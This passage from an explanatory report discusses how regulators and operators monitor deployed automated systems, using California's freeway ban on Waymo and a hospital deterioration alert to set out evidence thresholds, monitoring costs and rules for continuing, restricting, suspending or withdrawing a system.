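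The lack of collisions is a weak defence. Road workers rely on the cones to keep traffic away, and a regulator that waited for a car to hit a worker would be acting too late. Waymo's strong safety record is also weak evidence here, because its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Whether the incidents were "isolated" or "recurring" depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo is best placed to know that number, so resolving the dispute depends on who has access to the data.

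The ban was a reasonable partial stop because it removed the cars from the roads where an earlier remedy had failed and left them on the streets where the evidence for their safety is strongest. It has the same drawback as the restriction Austin wanted, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

The DMV acted within a week of the incidents, while NHTSA's inquiry into the school buses has lasted more than a year. A regulator that issues permits can attach conditions to them without first proving a defect. But *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV announced its order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. An earlier warning could have helped officials in other states with Waymo freeway service.

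The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that the cars must reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the DMV has set no timetable. "Reliably" needs to be defined by an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the cars get fewer than one closure in 1,000 wrong, for example, Waymo would have to pass 3,000 different closures without a mistake. Test drives could provide many of these, as long as Waymo counts as a failure each time a specialist had to stop the car from entering a closed lane.

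Some dangers require a response in less than a week. California's new rules also let local emergency officials, who can see a fire or flood firsthand, temporarily close an area to driverless cars, according to a DMV statement in Sierra Daily News. Any car already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended.

### Incentives and costs

Regulators still depend on operators to notice most problems, and operators have reasons not to look hard for them. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST workshops said customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring unless they see its value. Participants also said that developers face few requirements to consider the people their systems harm, and that some developers "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences.

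Sharing what monitoring finds can also hurt a company, while the benefits go largely to competitors and the public. An incident report may expose the company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, and its privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from releasing logs.

The costs include computing, human reviewers and experts, who are hard to hire. Long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite predicts a "monitorability tax": developers may have to use slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep them easy to monitor. An organisation with too few experts may not know what it is missing and may become overconfident. Procedures meant to protect people can also cause delays. One participant complained of waiting months for approval of field studies that were officially exempt from full ethical review.

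Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, which is the habit of looking where data are easiest to find. The hospital's software counts alarms automatically, but doctors spend 75 hours a month reading notes to learn whether patients benefited. Checking the alarms takes 190 hours, so the review adds about 40% to the alert's staff time. A finance director sees the cost of the review every month but never sees the patients it saves. The hospital should therefore budget for the review when it buys the alert, before anyone has to defend it as an extra.

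The workshop remarks are anonymous opinions and don't show how strong any of these pressures is. One participant asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Requiring the operator to commit in advance to how it will respond to a bad result partly addresses this concern, because it leaves less room for excuses.

### Deciding to continue, restrict, suspend or withdraw

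Participants in the same workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", levels of change that trigger a review or a correction. One said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The hospital can write its plan before the alert goes live, for example like this:

| Decision | Trigger | Who decides | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | All claims are within their thresholds | Clinical director, at a monthly review | None |
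| Restrict | Two alarms in a week reach nobody on one ward | Nurse in charge of that ward | Someone has found the cause, and 60 test alarms in a row reach a nurse |
| Suspend | A control chart shows the alert is missing more patients, or alarms fail on several wards and nobody knows why | Clinical director or the deputy on call | The repaired version passes a new silent trial |
| Withdraw | A second remedy fails, or a year of data shows no gain over the paper score | Hospital board | The hospital starts again with a replay on past cases |

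The evidence needed for a decision should depend on how much the decision would disrupt care. A nurse who returns one ward to the paper score for a night does little harm if the alert turns out to be working, so the nurse should be able to do it without permission or fear of blame. Withdrawing the alert everywhere affects 200 deteriorating patients a month, so the board should have stronger evidence before doing so.

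Each decision needs a named person, because a committee may take a week to meet. Someone must also hold that authority at 4 a.m. The clinical director should not be someone who championed the purchase or whose bonus depends on the alert's success. If a trigger for suspension is met, the alert should be switched off unless the director gives written reasons for keeping it on. Otherwise, people who want to keep using it can delay suspension by repeatedly asking for more data.

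Automatic triggers will sometimes stop a system that works. How much this matters depends on the fallback. Suppose staff reach 140 patients a month in time with a working alert and 120 with the paper score. With a faulty alert they reach only 100, because they wait for alarms that never sound. If *q* is the chance that the alert is faulty, then

expected patients reached with the alert on = 140 − 40 × *q*

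This is below 120 when *q* is more than 50%, so the director should suspend the alert once a fault is more likely than not. Suppose instead that nurses have stopped practising with the paper score and would reach only 110 patients with it. The director should then leave the alert on until *q* passes 75%, even when it is probably faulty. Letting the fallback get worse therefore makes it harder to justify stopping a bad system.

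The fallback needs evaluation too, since it may have its own faults, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did. While the alert is off, the hospital should keep measuring how many patients the staff reach, both to protect those patients and to have a current baseline for the repaired version.

Someone outside the project should check that the hospital has met the conditions for return, because after a month of working on paper everyone involved will want the alert back. The evidence should come from the repaired version and cover the situation that caused the failure. The alert can then return to a few wards first, with the old triggers still in place.
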